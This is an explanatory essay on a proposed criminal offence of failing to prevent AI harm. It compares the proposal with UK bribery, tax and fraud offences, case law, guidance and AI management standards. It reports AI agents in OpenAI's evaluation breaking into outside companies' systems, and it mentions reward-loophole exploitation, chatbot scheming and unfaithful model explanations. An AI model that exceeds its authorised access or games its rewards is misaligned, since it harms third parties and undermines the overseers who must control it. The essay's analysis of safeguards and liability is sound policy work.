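# What would count as adequate safety procedures in an offence of failing to prevent AI harm

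## What is a failure-to-prevent offence, and what would one for AI harm look like?

A failure-to-prevent offence is a crime that an organisation commits when somebody connected with it does a specified wrong and the organisation cannot prove that it had good enough procedures to stop them. Since 2010 the UK Parliament has created such offences for bribery, helping others to evade tax, and fraud, all of which assume a human wrongdoer. In late August, a few weeks after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into outside companies' systems, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Darryl Slabe, 2026) proposed a version in which the wrong would be harm done by an AI system.

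Failure-to-prevent offences exist because companies are hard to convict of ordinary crimes. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as an act, so to convict a company, a court has to attribute a person's act and state of mind to it. Countries differ on which people count for this purpose. In the United States, a company is criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their employment and for its benefit. English law has been narrower. Prosecutors traditionally had to prove guilt among the few people who directed the company, and recent statutes have extended this only to senior managers acting within their authority. A company can still escape conviction when an outside agent pays a bribe and nobody senior knew about it. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, prosecutors do not need to find a guilty manager, because the company's crime is letting the wrongdoing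 happen without proper precautions.

Every offence on this model has a triggering wrong, a link between the wrongdoer and the organisation, and a defence. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, the trigger is a bribe paid by an "associated person" (anyone who performs services for the organisation) to win it business or some other advantage. The organisation has a defence if it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. The Criminal Finances Act 2017 applies the same scheme to an associated person who criminally helps somebody else evade tax, such as a bank adviser who helps a client hide income. The bank can be liable even if it gained nothing, and the defence refers to "reasonable" rather than "adequate" procedures.

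The fraud offence came last, in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. It applies only to large organisations and came into force on 1 September 2025, according to Solicitors Journal's *Failure to prevent fraud*. An organisation is liable if an associated person, such as an employee or agent, commits fraud intending to benefit it, but having reasonable fraud prevention procedures is a defence. For each of these offences, the prosecutor must prove that the briber, helper or fraudster committed the underlying crime, but does not have to convict that person first.

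### Who has to prove what

The prosecution must prove the triggering wrong and the link beyond reasonable doubt, as in any criminal trial. The organisation must then prove the procedures defence, but only on the balance of probabilities, meaning the court must find it more likely than not that the procedures were good enough.

Slabe gives the usual reason for placing the burden of proof on the company: "The onus sits where the evidence sits, with the company." To prove that a bank's controls were poor, a prosecutor would need to reconstruct, from outside, years of training records, internal warnings and staffing decisions. The bank already has this evidence, and because it chose the controls, it can be expected to explain the choice. This departs from the ordinary rule that the accused does not have to prove anything, but its defenders accept this because the prosecution must still prove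 that a wrong occurred and that the organisation was connected with it.

Because the company must prove its defence, it is convicted if the evidence about its procedures is evenly balanced. For bribery this seldom matters much, since people broadly know what decent anti-bribery controls look like. It would matter more for AI, because specialists disagree about how well particular safeguards work, and that disagreement would count against the developer.

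### From a guilty person to a harmful system

The existing offences already cover some wrongdoing that involves AI. If an employee uses a language model to forge invoices for the employer's benefit, a person has committed fraud and section 199 applies, just as it would if the employee had used a typewriter. The offences are hard to apply when an AI system does something harmful that no human intended. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be an associated person, and it cannot commit a crime that depends on dishonesty or intent. Slabe calls the break-ins of 2026 criminal in substance but out of the law's reach. A human who had done the same things would have committed several offences.

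One option is to keep existing offences and change the rule of attribution. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has argued that where a firm controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law should treat the system's conduct as the firm's, much as it treats an employee's. Slabe finds this elegant but prefers a new offence. Attribution would not depend on a firm's precautions, so a careful firm would be as guilty as a reckless one. Prosecutors would also still have to prove a state of mind. Diamantis would infer one from patterns of harmful conduct, but a pattern may be hard to prove. Prosecutors would also have to fit the behaviour of software to the elements of a crime written for people.

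Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge who earlier led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences as a policy adviser in Australia, adapts section 199 to AI. The prosecution would have to prove that the defendant developed and deployed an AI system and that the system's conduct caused harm above a threshold fixed in the statute, but not that the system knew or intended anything. Deployment would include internal use as well as public release. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

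An offence of failing to prevent AI harm would replace the human wrongdoer that section 199 requires with the conduct of the system, and the underlying crime with harm. Without those elements, there would also be no requirement that somebody meant to benefit the organisation.

Removing the requirement that a human committed the act is the easier change to defend, since the offence is meant to cover harm caused by AI. Removing the requirement that the act was a crime is harder to defend. Bribery and fraud are always wrong, so a court applying the existing offences never has to decide whether the event the company failed to prevent was bad enough to punish. But software routinely causes losses lawfully, as when an automated trading system outbids a rival. An AI offence would therefore need a definition of harm and a threshold that separate punishable harm from ordinary losses. Slabe leaves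 both open. He gives no figure for the threshold and does not say whether deaths, financial loss and disrupted services would be measured on the same scale.

The defendant must have both developed and deployed the system, so a hospital that buys a finished model and runs it badly would fall outside the offence. It is unclear whether the offence would cover a company that trains someone else's model further. The offence deliberately includes internal use. This matters because the agents in the July break-ins were running in OpenAI's own evaluation, so an offence limited to released products would not have covered them.

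Slabe words the causation requirement in two ways. His list of elements requires the system to have caused the harm, but his later summary would also be satisfied if the system "materially contributed". If a user asks a chatbot for help with an attack and then carries it out, the user arguably caused the harm under the narrower wording, but under the wider one the developer may have to defend its safeguards. The defence mentions assistance and encouragement, which suggests that Slabe wants the wider reading, but a drafter would need to write it into the elements.

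Slabe argues that the structure would not be foreign to American law, although its closest models are British. The Supreme Court has twice upheld a senior officer's conviction for violations that employees had committed, in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975). An officer could be convicted without having taken part in the violations or known about them, but had a defence if he could show that he had been powerless to prevent them. Both cases concerned individuals. For companies, Slabe points to the federal crime of wilfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, which was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. The analogy is useful but partial, because the prosecution must prove wilfulness for that crime, whereas Slabe's offence would leave the whole question of fault to the defence.

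### Two nearby proposals in Britain

British lawmakers had considered a related idea some months earlier. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, promoted amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have made it a crime to supply certain harmful chatbots. In her speech of 18 March, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she described the same gap that troubled Slabe. When a chatbot entraps a child, she said, the police do not recognise it as a person and so have no perpetrator to pursue.

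The amendments, which UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Motions and Amendments* sets out in full, contained two main offences. A provider could commit the first by supplying a chatbot that produced content promoting terrorism or violence or threatening national security, and the second by supplying one that produced illegal content or, for users under 18, content harmful to children. Failing to assess or deal with the risks was a separate crime. Under the terrorism clause, a provider could commit it by releasing an unassessed chatbot that had never produced anything dangerous, whereas the failure-to-prevent model imposes no liability until a wrong has occurred. The amendments also applied to individuals, who could be imprisoned for up to five years.

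For the risk assessment in the general offence, a provider had to identify the risk of harm by means that included product testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), consider the choice of underlying models and data, update the assessment when the design changed, and record it in an understandable form. For chatbots designed for companionship, the assessment also had to cover addictive design, emotional manipulation and scheming. The burden of proof was again reversed. Apart from special cases such as testing and crime detection, the accused had to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users an accessible way to report bad content.

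Such detailed requirements carry their own risks. One paragraph on companion chatbots, read literally, requires the provider to ensure that the chatbot uses language suggesting that the relationship should exclude others. The drafters almost certainly meant to require providers to prevent such language, so a company that followed the text would cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

None of this became law. The Lords agreed to the chatbot offences without government sponsorship (House of Commons Library, 2026), but the Commons rejected them. It proposed instead that ministers be required to report, by 31 December 2026, on progress towards regulations about illegal AI-generated content. In the April debate (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson defended this as a coherent approach under the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires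 online services to manage illegal content under the supervision of the regulator Ofcom. Kidron replied that the planned regulations did not extend to enforcement or redress. On 16 April, peers voted 121 to 115 against her motion to insist on the amendments (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026).

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) therefore gives ministers a power to make regulations instead of creating the crime the Lords had wanted. Section 248 lets them amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit certain offences, and the regulations may give Ofcom power to impose financial penalties. *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, concludes that the Act only lays the groundwork for regulating chatbots. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act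 2026* describes a new offence of making available chatbots that generate prohibited content, but that does not fit the April vote. The Act did create crimes, which companies can commit, of making or supplying AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images. Those crimes target what a tool is made for, so they are not aimed at general-purpose models that go wrong.

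The other British proposal concerns fraud on online platforms. *Fraud in the Digital Age*, published on 14 July 2026, is the second report of the government-commissioned Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences, chaired by the barrister Jonathan Fisher KC. According to Solicitors Journal, Fisher objects that section 199 covers fraud by a company's own people but not by a platform's users, even when the platform earns advertising revenue from the scam. His Recommendation 2 is a new corporate offence of failing to prevent fraud on a company's own platform, if users encounter one another's content there.

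Simmons & Simmons' *The Fisher Fraud report* (2026) notes that the new offence would share only its name with the existing one, because it would seem to need neither an associated person nor a benefit to the company. That takes it partway to an AI offence, since the person who commits the crime may be a stranger to the defendant, but a human must still commit a recognised crime. The proposal uses the Online Safety Act's definition of a platform, which generally excludes chatbots that talk only to their own user, so the offence would not cover most chatbots unless ministers used their new power to widen the definition. It is uncertain whether the proposal will become law. The government has promised to consider the review's 47 recommendations carefully (LSE, 2026), but Simmons & Simmons suggests that ministers may think Ofcom's existing powers are incentive enough, which is close to the argument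 that defeated the chatbot amendments.

| Offence | Triggering wrong | Link to the defendant | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery (2010) | A bribe | Associated person seeking business or an advantage for the organisation | Adequate procedures |
| Facilitating tax evasion (2017) | Criminal help with another's tax evasion | Associated person acting as such | Reasonable procedures |
| Fraud (2023, in force 2025) | A fraud | Associated person meaning to benefit a large organisation | Reasonable procedures |
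| Chatbots (Lords amendments, dropped April 2026) | Prohibited content, or a failure to assess or manage its risk | Defendant supplied the chatbot | Reasonable steps with a written risk assessment, and a way for users to report content |
| Fraud on platforms (proposed July 2026) | A fraud by a user | It happened on the defendant's platform | Probably reasonable procedures |
| AI harm (proposed August 2026) | Harm above a threshold | Defendant developed and deployed the AI system | Reasonable precautions and due diligence |

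### What a trial would be about

No jurisdiction appears to have enacted a failure-to-prevent offence for AI harm. The main evidence is Slabe's statement, on 28 August 2026, that no criminal offence squarely fits what the agents did. He was writing about the United States and England, so the evidence is weaker for other countries. The FRONTIER Act, a bill then before Congress, would introduce transparency reports, incident reporting and independent audits. Slabe thinks it would improve matters but would not mark any conduct as wrongful. His own proposal is an article with no draft clauses, and no legislature has taken it up.

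If a legislature created such an offence, the parties in court would argue mostly about precautions. A developer could rarely deny having built and deployed its own model. Harm above the threshold would usually be visible in the victim's records, and sometimes the developer would already have published an account of it, as OpenAI did in August. Causation would be disputed in cases of misuse by customers, and lawyers would certainly fight over the threshold. But in the case that prompted the proposal, where a company's own agents did the damage during its own test, the company could argue little except that it had been careful enough. Slabe welcomes this. He expects few convictions and values the offence chiefly for its effect on how the industry behaves. In his view, any prosecution would become "a trial of the safeguards, with evidence, in public."

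The court would then need a standard for judging the safeguards, and his article does not supply one. It uses "reasonable precautions" in the defence and "all reasonable care" a few paragraphs later, which may be different standards, and it names no test, document or control that would satisfy either.

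## What do "adequate" and "reasonable" procedures mean in the offences that exist?

Slabe's wording matches none of the existing failure-to-prevent offences. "Reasonable precautions" and "due diligence" resemble a defence in British consumer and food law, while the bribery, tax, fraud, and health and safety offences use different tests.

| Test | Where it applies | What the defendant must prove |
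|---|---|---|
| Adequate procedures | Bribery Act 2010 | It had adequate procedures designed to prevent associated persons from bribing |
| Procedures reasonable in all the circumstances | Tax offences (2017) and fraud offence (2023) | It had such procedures, or nobody could reasonably have expected it to have any |
| So far as is reasonably practicable | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | It was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did |
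| All reasonable precautions and all due diligence | Consumer and regulatory statutes such as the Food Safety Act 1990 | It took every reasonable precaution and took proper care to keep its system working |

### How far the tests differ

Lawyers have disagreed about whether "adequate" is stricter or looser than "reasonable". Allison Clare QC, a barrister writing in New Law Journal (2021), notes that "adequate" could be judged with hindsight, whereas "reasonable in all the circumstances" is arguably more generous because it refers to what was reasonable at the time. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Bribery Act 2010* (2021), Baroness Bowles recalled the opposite view. When Parliament was considering the Bribery Act, "all circumstances" had seemed too high a standard and "adequate" had seemed the lower bar.

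A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2019 concluded that "adequate" means nothing stricter than "reasonable in all the circumstances", and recommended that the official guidance make this clear. The senior judge Sir Brian Leveson had told the committee he would be very happy to accept that reading. In the Ministry of Justice's *Government response to the House of Lords Select Committee* (2019), ministers agreed that the contrast between "adequate" and "reasonable" was "a distinction without a difference", but did not promise to amend the guidance. For the later fraud offence, Parliament chose "reasonable", the word the committee had preferred for any new offence. None of these opinions binds a court, but they make it unlikely that a judge would treat "adequate" as the higher standard.

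The health and safety test is more demanding about cost. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), courts have expected an employer to take a precaution unless its cost in money, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. An employer therefore cannot reject a safeguard just because it costs somewhat more than the harm it would probably prevent. The likelihood of the harm also matters. *The prosecution report*, written for inspectors by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, cites *R v HTM* (2006), in which the Court of Appeal held that likelihood includes some consideration of what was reasonably foreseeable. HSE also advises inspectors to bring evidence of what the accused could practicably have done, such as industry guidance or expert testimony, even though the accused bears the burden of proof. A prosecutor of an AI developer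 would probably need to do the same, because jurors don't know from everyday experience what a well-run AI laboratory does.

The consumer law test requires all reasonable precautions, so a prosecutor can concentrate on one cheap safeguard that the company left out. If the procedures only have to be reasonable, a court can instead look at them as a whole and forgive a gap. Slabe's two descriptions of the required care differ on the word "all", which could decide a case against a developer with dozens of safeguards and one obvious omission.

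### The Skansen trial

A jury considered the adequate procedures defence in February 2018, when the Crown Prosecution Service prosecuted Skansen Interiors, a London office refurbishment company with about 30 staff. The most detailed account is *The Jury is Out on Compliance*, by the company's own lawyers, Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson. Skansen's managing director had arranged to pay a project manager at a property company to win two contracts worth £6 million. Skansen paid him £10,000, and another £29,000 was due when the work finished. In January 2014 a new chief executive became suspicious, started an investigation and introduced the company's first anti-bribery policy. The managing director agreed to follow the policy and, a few days later, tried to make the last payment. The company stopped it, dismissed him and reported the matter to the police. He and the project manager pleaded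 guilty to bribery offences, but the company contested its charge.

Skansen argued that a business run from one open-plan room did not need elaborate controls, and that its staff did not need a detailed policy to know not to pay bribes. It already had policies requiring honest dealing, one of them displayed on the office wall. Several people had to approve each invoice, the contracts prohibited bribery, and the company had stopped the largest payment. The prosecution replied that Skansen had few records of any compliance effort from the time of the bribes. Nobody had checked that staff had read the policies, nobody was responsible for preventing bribery, and the company had done nothing in response to the Bribery Act.

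According to New Law Journal, the judge told the jurors that adequacy was entirely for them to decide and that both words had their everyday meaning. The jury convicted after a two-day trial, Law Gazette reported. Because the company was dormant and had no assets, the judge could impose only an absolute discharge, which carries no punishment.

Juries do not give reasons, so nobody knows which of Skansen's failings mattered. The facts were also unusually bad for the company, since its managing director had arranged the bribes himself. Barry and Richard (2018), in *Killing a corpse and a shot in the foot*, doubt that the case sets any precedent. Their doubt is legally fair, but the trial shows that a jury may reject general honesty policies and ordinary accounting controls as a defence, even for a small firm. An AI developer relying only on its terms of use and ordinary IT security would be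 in a similar position.

Skansen could not have undone its offence by stopping the last payment, because a person commits bribery by offering a bribe, whether or not anyone pays it. Slabe's offence, by contrast, would require harm, so a developer that intervened late but shut down an AI agent before it did any damage would have committed no offence.

Clare thought in July 2021 that Skansen was still the only contested case in which a company had relied on the defence. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes serious bribery and fraud, has since brought more cases, but none has produced a model of adequate procedures. A&O Shearman's *UK SFO new corporate compliance guidance*, written after the SFO revised its guidance in November 2025, finds that a common theme in all the SFO's prosecutions and settlements for failure to prevent bribery is that the companies had policies,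 but staff sidestepped them and managers did not enforce them.

### The six principles, applied to an AI developer

Official guidance is more specific than the statutes. The Ministry of Justice's 2011 bribery guidance and the Home Office's fraud guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), contain the same six principles: top-level commitment, risk assessment, proportionate procedures, due diligence, communication (including training), and monitoring and review. The Home Office guidance mentions AI only as something that could create opportunities for fraud or help detect it, so applying the principles to an AI developer requires some inference.

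Top-level commitment is the easiest principle to apply to AI. The Home Office expects directors to reject fraud even when that means delays or lost business, to fund prevention over the long term, and to give the head of compliance direct access to the board. An AI developer's directors could similarly commit to holding back a model that fails its safety tests, pay for the testing, and give the head of safety the same access. But the Home Office also expects leaders to influence behaviour by example, which only works on people. Employees who see their managers turn down dishonest profit may do the same. A model's behaviour depends on how the developer trained it, so a good safety culture changes what the model does only indirectly, through better decisions by the people who build it.

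The Home Office recommends that risk assessments consider the "fraud triangle" of opportunity, motive and rationalisation. To assess opportunity, an employer considers what each employee can access, how closely anyone supervises them and how likely they are to be caught. A developer can do the same for an AI agent by considering which tools, passwords and networks it can use, and whether anyone is watching it. The developer also has to run evaluations to find out what the model can do, because its abilities may not be obvious in advance.

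Motive is harder to apply to AI. The Home Office asks companies whether their bonuses encourage fraud, and a manager can guess that a salesperson on commission will be tempted to mis-sell. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, offers a loose parallel, because a model can learn to obtain the reward in ways its developers did not intend. Developers can look for loopholes in the rewards they set, but they cannot easily predict from those rewards what the model will do in other settings. Rationalisation, meaning the excuses people make to themselves, has no dependable equivalent, because a model may do harm without producing any excuse, and any explanation it gives afterwards may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

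The principle of proportionate procedures covers the controls themselves, some of which suit software well. Companies limit access to sensitive data and divide up tasks so that no one person can complete a fraud alone. Similarly, a developer can run agents in a sandbox (a computing environment cut off from other systems), give them only the permissions they need and require a person to approve risky actions. The Home Office recommends that people who did not write the fraud prevention plan test it, and a developer can have a team that did not build its safeguards attack them. Disciplinary sanctions rely on fraudsters fearing the loss of a job or prison, and nobody should count on a model responding to such threats.

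Under the Home Office's guidance, a company should also do more where it has more control over the person acting for it. That implies a high standard for AI developers that run their own models. They can restrict, retrain or switch off a model, which is more control than any employer has over its staff. A developer loses most of that control once it publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that allow anyone to run a copy, so it would have to take almost all its reasonable precautions before release. Health and safety law may be a better guide here than fraud law. Under British workplace safety regulations, employers must avoid hazards or tackle them at source before relying on instructions to workers, and the same order makes sense for software.

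The Home Office describes due diligence as checking the trading history, professional status and contract terms of people who provide services for the company. An AI developer would need to check its contractors and data suppliers, as well as customers who want access to dangerous capabilities, even though customers are not ordinarily associated persons under the fraud offence. The closest equivalent for the model itself is evaluation before deployment. Unlike an employee, a new model has no work history, so its developer can rely only on test results and the record of earlier models, which may have behaved differently.

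Communication and training raise a similar problem. Engineers, like accountants, need to know the rules and how to report concerns safely. A company can show that its staff have had anti-fraud training by producing attendance records and test scores. Training a model, however, is an engineering process, and the only useful evidence that it worked is how the model behaves. In the Skansen case, the new chief executive emailed his policy to all staff and had them click a button to accept it, which the prosecution contrasted favourably with the company's earlier practice. But the managing director had also accepted the policy, days before he tried to make the final payment. A model's statement that it will obey a rule would be even weaker evidence than an employee's acceptance.

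Monitoring and review suits AI well in one respect, because a developer can log what an agent does in far more detail than an employer could record an employee's work. But the Home Office guidance relies heavily on colleagues noticing fraud and speaking up, and people cannot watch thousands of agents at once. A developer would need automated monitoring that can stop an agent quickly, and would have to show that somebody acted on the alerts.

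### What following the guidance is worth

Section 204 of the 2023 Act required the government to publish the fraud guidance, but the guidance is advisory. According to the Home Office, courts will take a company's adherence to the principles into account. Departing from the suggested procedures does not automatically defeat the defence, because a court may find that different procedures were reasonable. The Home Office also says explicitly that the guidance is not a safe harbour, because even strict compliance may be insufficient if a company has unusual risks that it has not addressed. An AI developer would struggle to avoid this exception, because almost every serious risk of a new model would be unusual by the standards of guidance written for fraud.

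The Home Office is stricter about risk assessment than about most of the other steps. A company may sometimes decide not to guard against a particular risk, provided that it records the decision and who authorised it, but it will rarely be reasonable not to have assessed the risks at all. If a company has not reviewed its assessment recently enough, a court may decide that the assessment was unfit for purpose and that reasonable procedures were not in place. Companies typically review their assessments at regular intervals, such as once a year, but the Home Office tells them to consider whether outside events call for an earlier review. An annual review would be too slow for a developer that releases several models a year or gives an existing model new tools. It would be more sensible for such a developer to review its assessment whenever there is a change in what the system can do or what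 it can reach.

Companies cannot rely on obeying other regulations. The Home Office gives the example of packaging firms, which must already follow rules on recycling records. If someone at such a firm issues fraudulent records, being subject to those rules is not a defence by itself. The firm has to examine whether its existing processes would prevent the fraud and improve them if they would not. Financial audits and the corporate governance code for listed companies may also help the defence but are not enough by themselves. On this approach, an AI developer could use its privacy or cybersecurity compliance as evidence only so far as it dealt with the harm that happened. For example, a company might protect its customers' data perfectly but do nothing to stop its agents from attacking somebody else's systems.

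### How prosecutors judge a compliance programme

Most companies will have to persuade a prosecutor before they have to persuade a jury. Slaughter and May's *SFO turns the spotlight on corporate compliance programmes* summarises the six situations, set out in the SFO's revised guidance, in which the SFO may need to evaluate a compliance programme. Prosecutors consider the programme when deciding whether a prosecution is in the public interest, and whether to invite the company to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement, a court-approved deal that suspends the charge while the company meets certain conditions. They may also consider it when setting those conditions, when assessing the adequate or reasonable procedures defence, and at sentencing. For the bribery defence, the SFO compares a company's procedures with the Ministry of Justice's six principles, according to Mondaq's *New SFO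 guidance clarifies approach to compliance procedures*.

The defence depends on the procedures in place when the wrong happened. A developer that rebuilt its safeguards after an incident could use the new ones to argue against prosecution or for a lighter sentence, but not to prove the defence. For that, it would need dated evidence of what it had in place before the incident. Skansen's lack of such records was one of the prosecution's main criticisms.

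### Why procedures that failed can still have been adequate

A company can prove that its procedures were good enough even though they did not prevent the wrongdoing. A failure-to-prevent case only arises when prevention has failed, so if failure proved that the procedures were inadequate, no company could ever use the defence. Clare makes this argument from the wording of the Bribery Act. The government took the same view in 2019 and thought a company with reasonable procedures was very unlikely to lose the defence because of one bribe.

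The Law Commission, the official body that proposed the bribery offence, wanted to separate lapses that even good systems cannot eliminate from lapses that reveal a missing or inadequate system. New Law Journal describes its two narrow examples of lapses that could happen at a company with adequate procedures. In one, an employee who joined through a recent takeover does not yet fully understand the new anti-bribery rules. In the other, the employee responsible for checks is distracted by looking for another job.

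The House of Lords had applied a similar idea to consumer law in *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full amount because the manager had not checked the shelves properly. The Lords held that Tesco had exercised due diligence, because it had a proper system for supervising its shops and the manager's mistake was not the company's own failure.

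The number of lapses matters in judging whether procedures were adequate, but it is not decisive. Clare compares three deferred prosecution agreements. Rolls-Royce had extensive anti-bribery policies during more than 20 years of alleged bribery across several countries, which suggested a fault in the organisation. At Airbus, people could easily bypass the procedures. Standard Bank's case involved one deal, yet prosecutors considered its procedures inadequate, partly because a key policy was unclear and staff were not alert enough to the risk of corruption.

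This reasoning is harder to apply to AI, because the copies of a model share the same flaws. One employee taking a bribe is little evidence that thousands of others would, but if one copy of a model breaks into a company's network, other copies might do the same in similar circumstances. A prosecutor could therefore argue that any serious failure of a model is systematic, even if it has happened only once. The developer could reply that the failure arose from a rare combination of circumstances that thorough testing would not have revealed, and that its procedures should be judged on the testing and containment, as Tesco's were judged on its system of supervision. Both arguments are reasonable, and the existing offences give a court little help in choosing between them. The developer's argument would be much weaker if the developer had already seen the same behaviour in testing or in an earlier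 incident and had released the model without fixing it.

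## Could compliance with technical standards and risk management frameworks be enough?

An AI developer on trial could try to prove its defence by showing that it followed expert guidance on managing AI. The two best-known documents are ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued in 2023, and the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company could follow both conscientiously and still run a dangerous model, because they describe how to manage risk but mostly leave the company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

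### What the two documents require

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, checks and records through which an organisation controls its work on AI. According to Davies's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an organisation must implement the main clauses to be certified. The certification body TÜV NORD places these requirements in clauses 4 to 10.

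| Clause | What the organisation must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Define which AI activities the management system covers | How wide the coverage is |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | What the policy commits it to |
| 6. Planning | Assess AI risks, choose how to treat them, and plan assessments of the effects on people | Which risks are acceptable |
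| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documentation | How much to spend |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the planned assessments and treatments and keep the results | How often to repeat them |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and report to top management | What to measure |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | Which corrections are sufficient |

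Clauses 6 and 8 of ISO 42001 would probably matter most in court. *The ISO 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024), by Schellman, another certification body, distinguishes them from older ISO standards because they deal with AI's interactions with people. A developer has to assess what its system could do to outsiders, and the record of that assessment would show what the developer knew before the harm occurred.

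Annex A of ISO 42001 adds controls on subjects such as testing, data and incident reporting. An organisation may leave out a control that does not apply to it if it documents the reason, as Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?* explains. It may adopt, modify or ignore the guidance in Annex B on how to implement the controls. This flexibility makes sense for a standard that a hospital and a software company can both use, but it means two certified organisations may have very different safeguards.

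The NIST framework is voluntary and has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies and decides who is accountable. Under Map, it works out where it will use a system and what could go wrong. It tests and tracks those risks under Measure, and decides what to do about them under Manage. Each function lists outcomes for the organisation to achieve. The most demanding for present purposes is Measure 2.6, under which the organisation demonstrates that a system is safe to deploy, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's risk tolerance and that the system can fail safely. But NIST explicitly does not prescribe the risk tolerance, so a reckless company could set a high one and stay within it.

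### Process and performance

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which auditors use to check that an organisation has a process and follows it. For example, one control in Annex A requires an organisation to define and document how it will verify and validate an AI system, and to specify criteria for doing so, but the organisation writes those criteria itself. A technical standard, by contrast, sets a level of performance that a product must reach and that the manufacturer cannot change. Under the 2012 edition of EN 397, the European standard for industrial safety helmets, a tester drops a five-kilogram weight onto the helmet from a height of one metre, and no more than five kilonewtons of force may reach the dummy head underneath.

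A court could apply a technical standard much more easily than a risk management framework, because a product such as a helmet either passes or fails the standard's tests. But such a standard is hard to write for the behaviour of a general-purpose model. A helmet has one main job and faces predictable loads, whereas an AI agent can do thousands of different tasks, and specialists have not agreed on a test that would predict its behaviour in all of them.

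A draft European cybersecurity standard comes somewhat closer. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, it provides objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure adequately achieves a given goal related to a vulnerability. National standards bodies received the draft for comment in May 2026, and publication is expected on 12 January 2027. The standard concerns weaknesses in AI systems themselves, so it would be of limited use in judging a developer whose agent attacked somebody else's system.

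### What a certificate attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system and doesn't mean that anyone has approved its individual AI systems, as the compliance company Speeki points out. It is evidence that an auditor examined the process and found it met the standard. Certification bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which covers the length of audits, follow-up surveillance, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates (iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006*). A certificate that a developer has kept through several surveillance audits is therefore better evidence than a new one, leaving aside the auditors' independence.

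A prosecutor would want to check the certificate's scope first. Clause 4 lets the organisation define what its management system covers, so a developer could have a valid certificate that covers its customer products but not its research laboratory. That certificate would be almost irrelevant to a break-in by agents during an internal evaluation. NIST issues no certificates, so a claim to follow its framework is normally the company's own description of what it does, and the company would have to prove it with records.

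### Do certified organisations have fewer accidents?

The developer could reply that a good process makes harm less likely, even if nobody has certified the model. Research on workplace safety offers some support for this. OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 later replaced, was a management-system standard for occupational health and safety. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it dealt with procedures and set no maximum rate of harm.

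*Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) compared workplaces certified to a safety management standard with similar uncertified ones, using data from certification companies and injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces that obtained certification already tended to have fewer injuries beforehand. After certification, their injury and illness cases fell by about 20 per cent relative to the comparison group. Certification was therefore a sign of a safer workplace, and adopting the standard may also have improved safety.

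The second conclusion is less certain than the first. Companies chose whether to seek certification, and matching them with similar companies can only account for differences that appear in the data. A new manager who cared about safety might have applied for the certificate and also reduced injuries in other ways. The results also depend on companies recording injuries consistently. Even if the standard caused the whole 20 per cent reduction, most injuries remained, so a certificate could not show that a particular workplace had taken every reasonable precaution.

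What a standard covers also matters. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which adopted ISO 9001, a general quality management standard. Injury rates fell slightly at the companies that adopted it, but total injury costs did not. Similarly, a standard for managing AI in general may not reduce a specific danger such as unauthorised hacking.

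The findings on common injuries may also not extend to rare disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had mistakenly treated falling personal injury rates as evidence that its refineries were managing the risk of major accidents acceptably. An AI developer could similarly reduce everyday problems, such as wrong answers and privacy complaints, without becoming better at containing its agents. No comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001 appears to exist, and one would be difficult to do for frontier developers because there are few of them and serious incidents are uncommon.

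### The presumption of conformity in Europe

European Union law gives some standards legal effect. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, to manage risks, test their systems and keep documentation. Providers can meet these duties by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If the Commission decides that a standard accurately reflects the law, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard then carries a presumption of conformity (European Commission's *General FAQ*), so authorities must start by assuming that a provider that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

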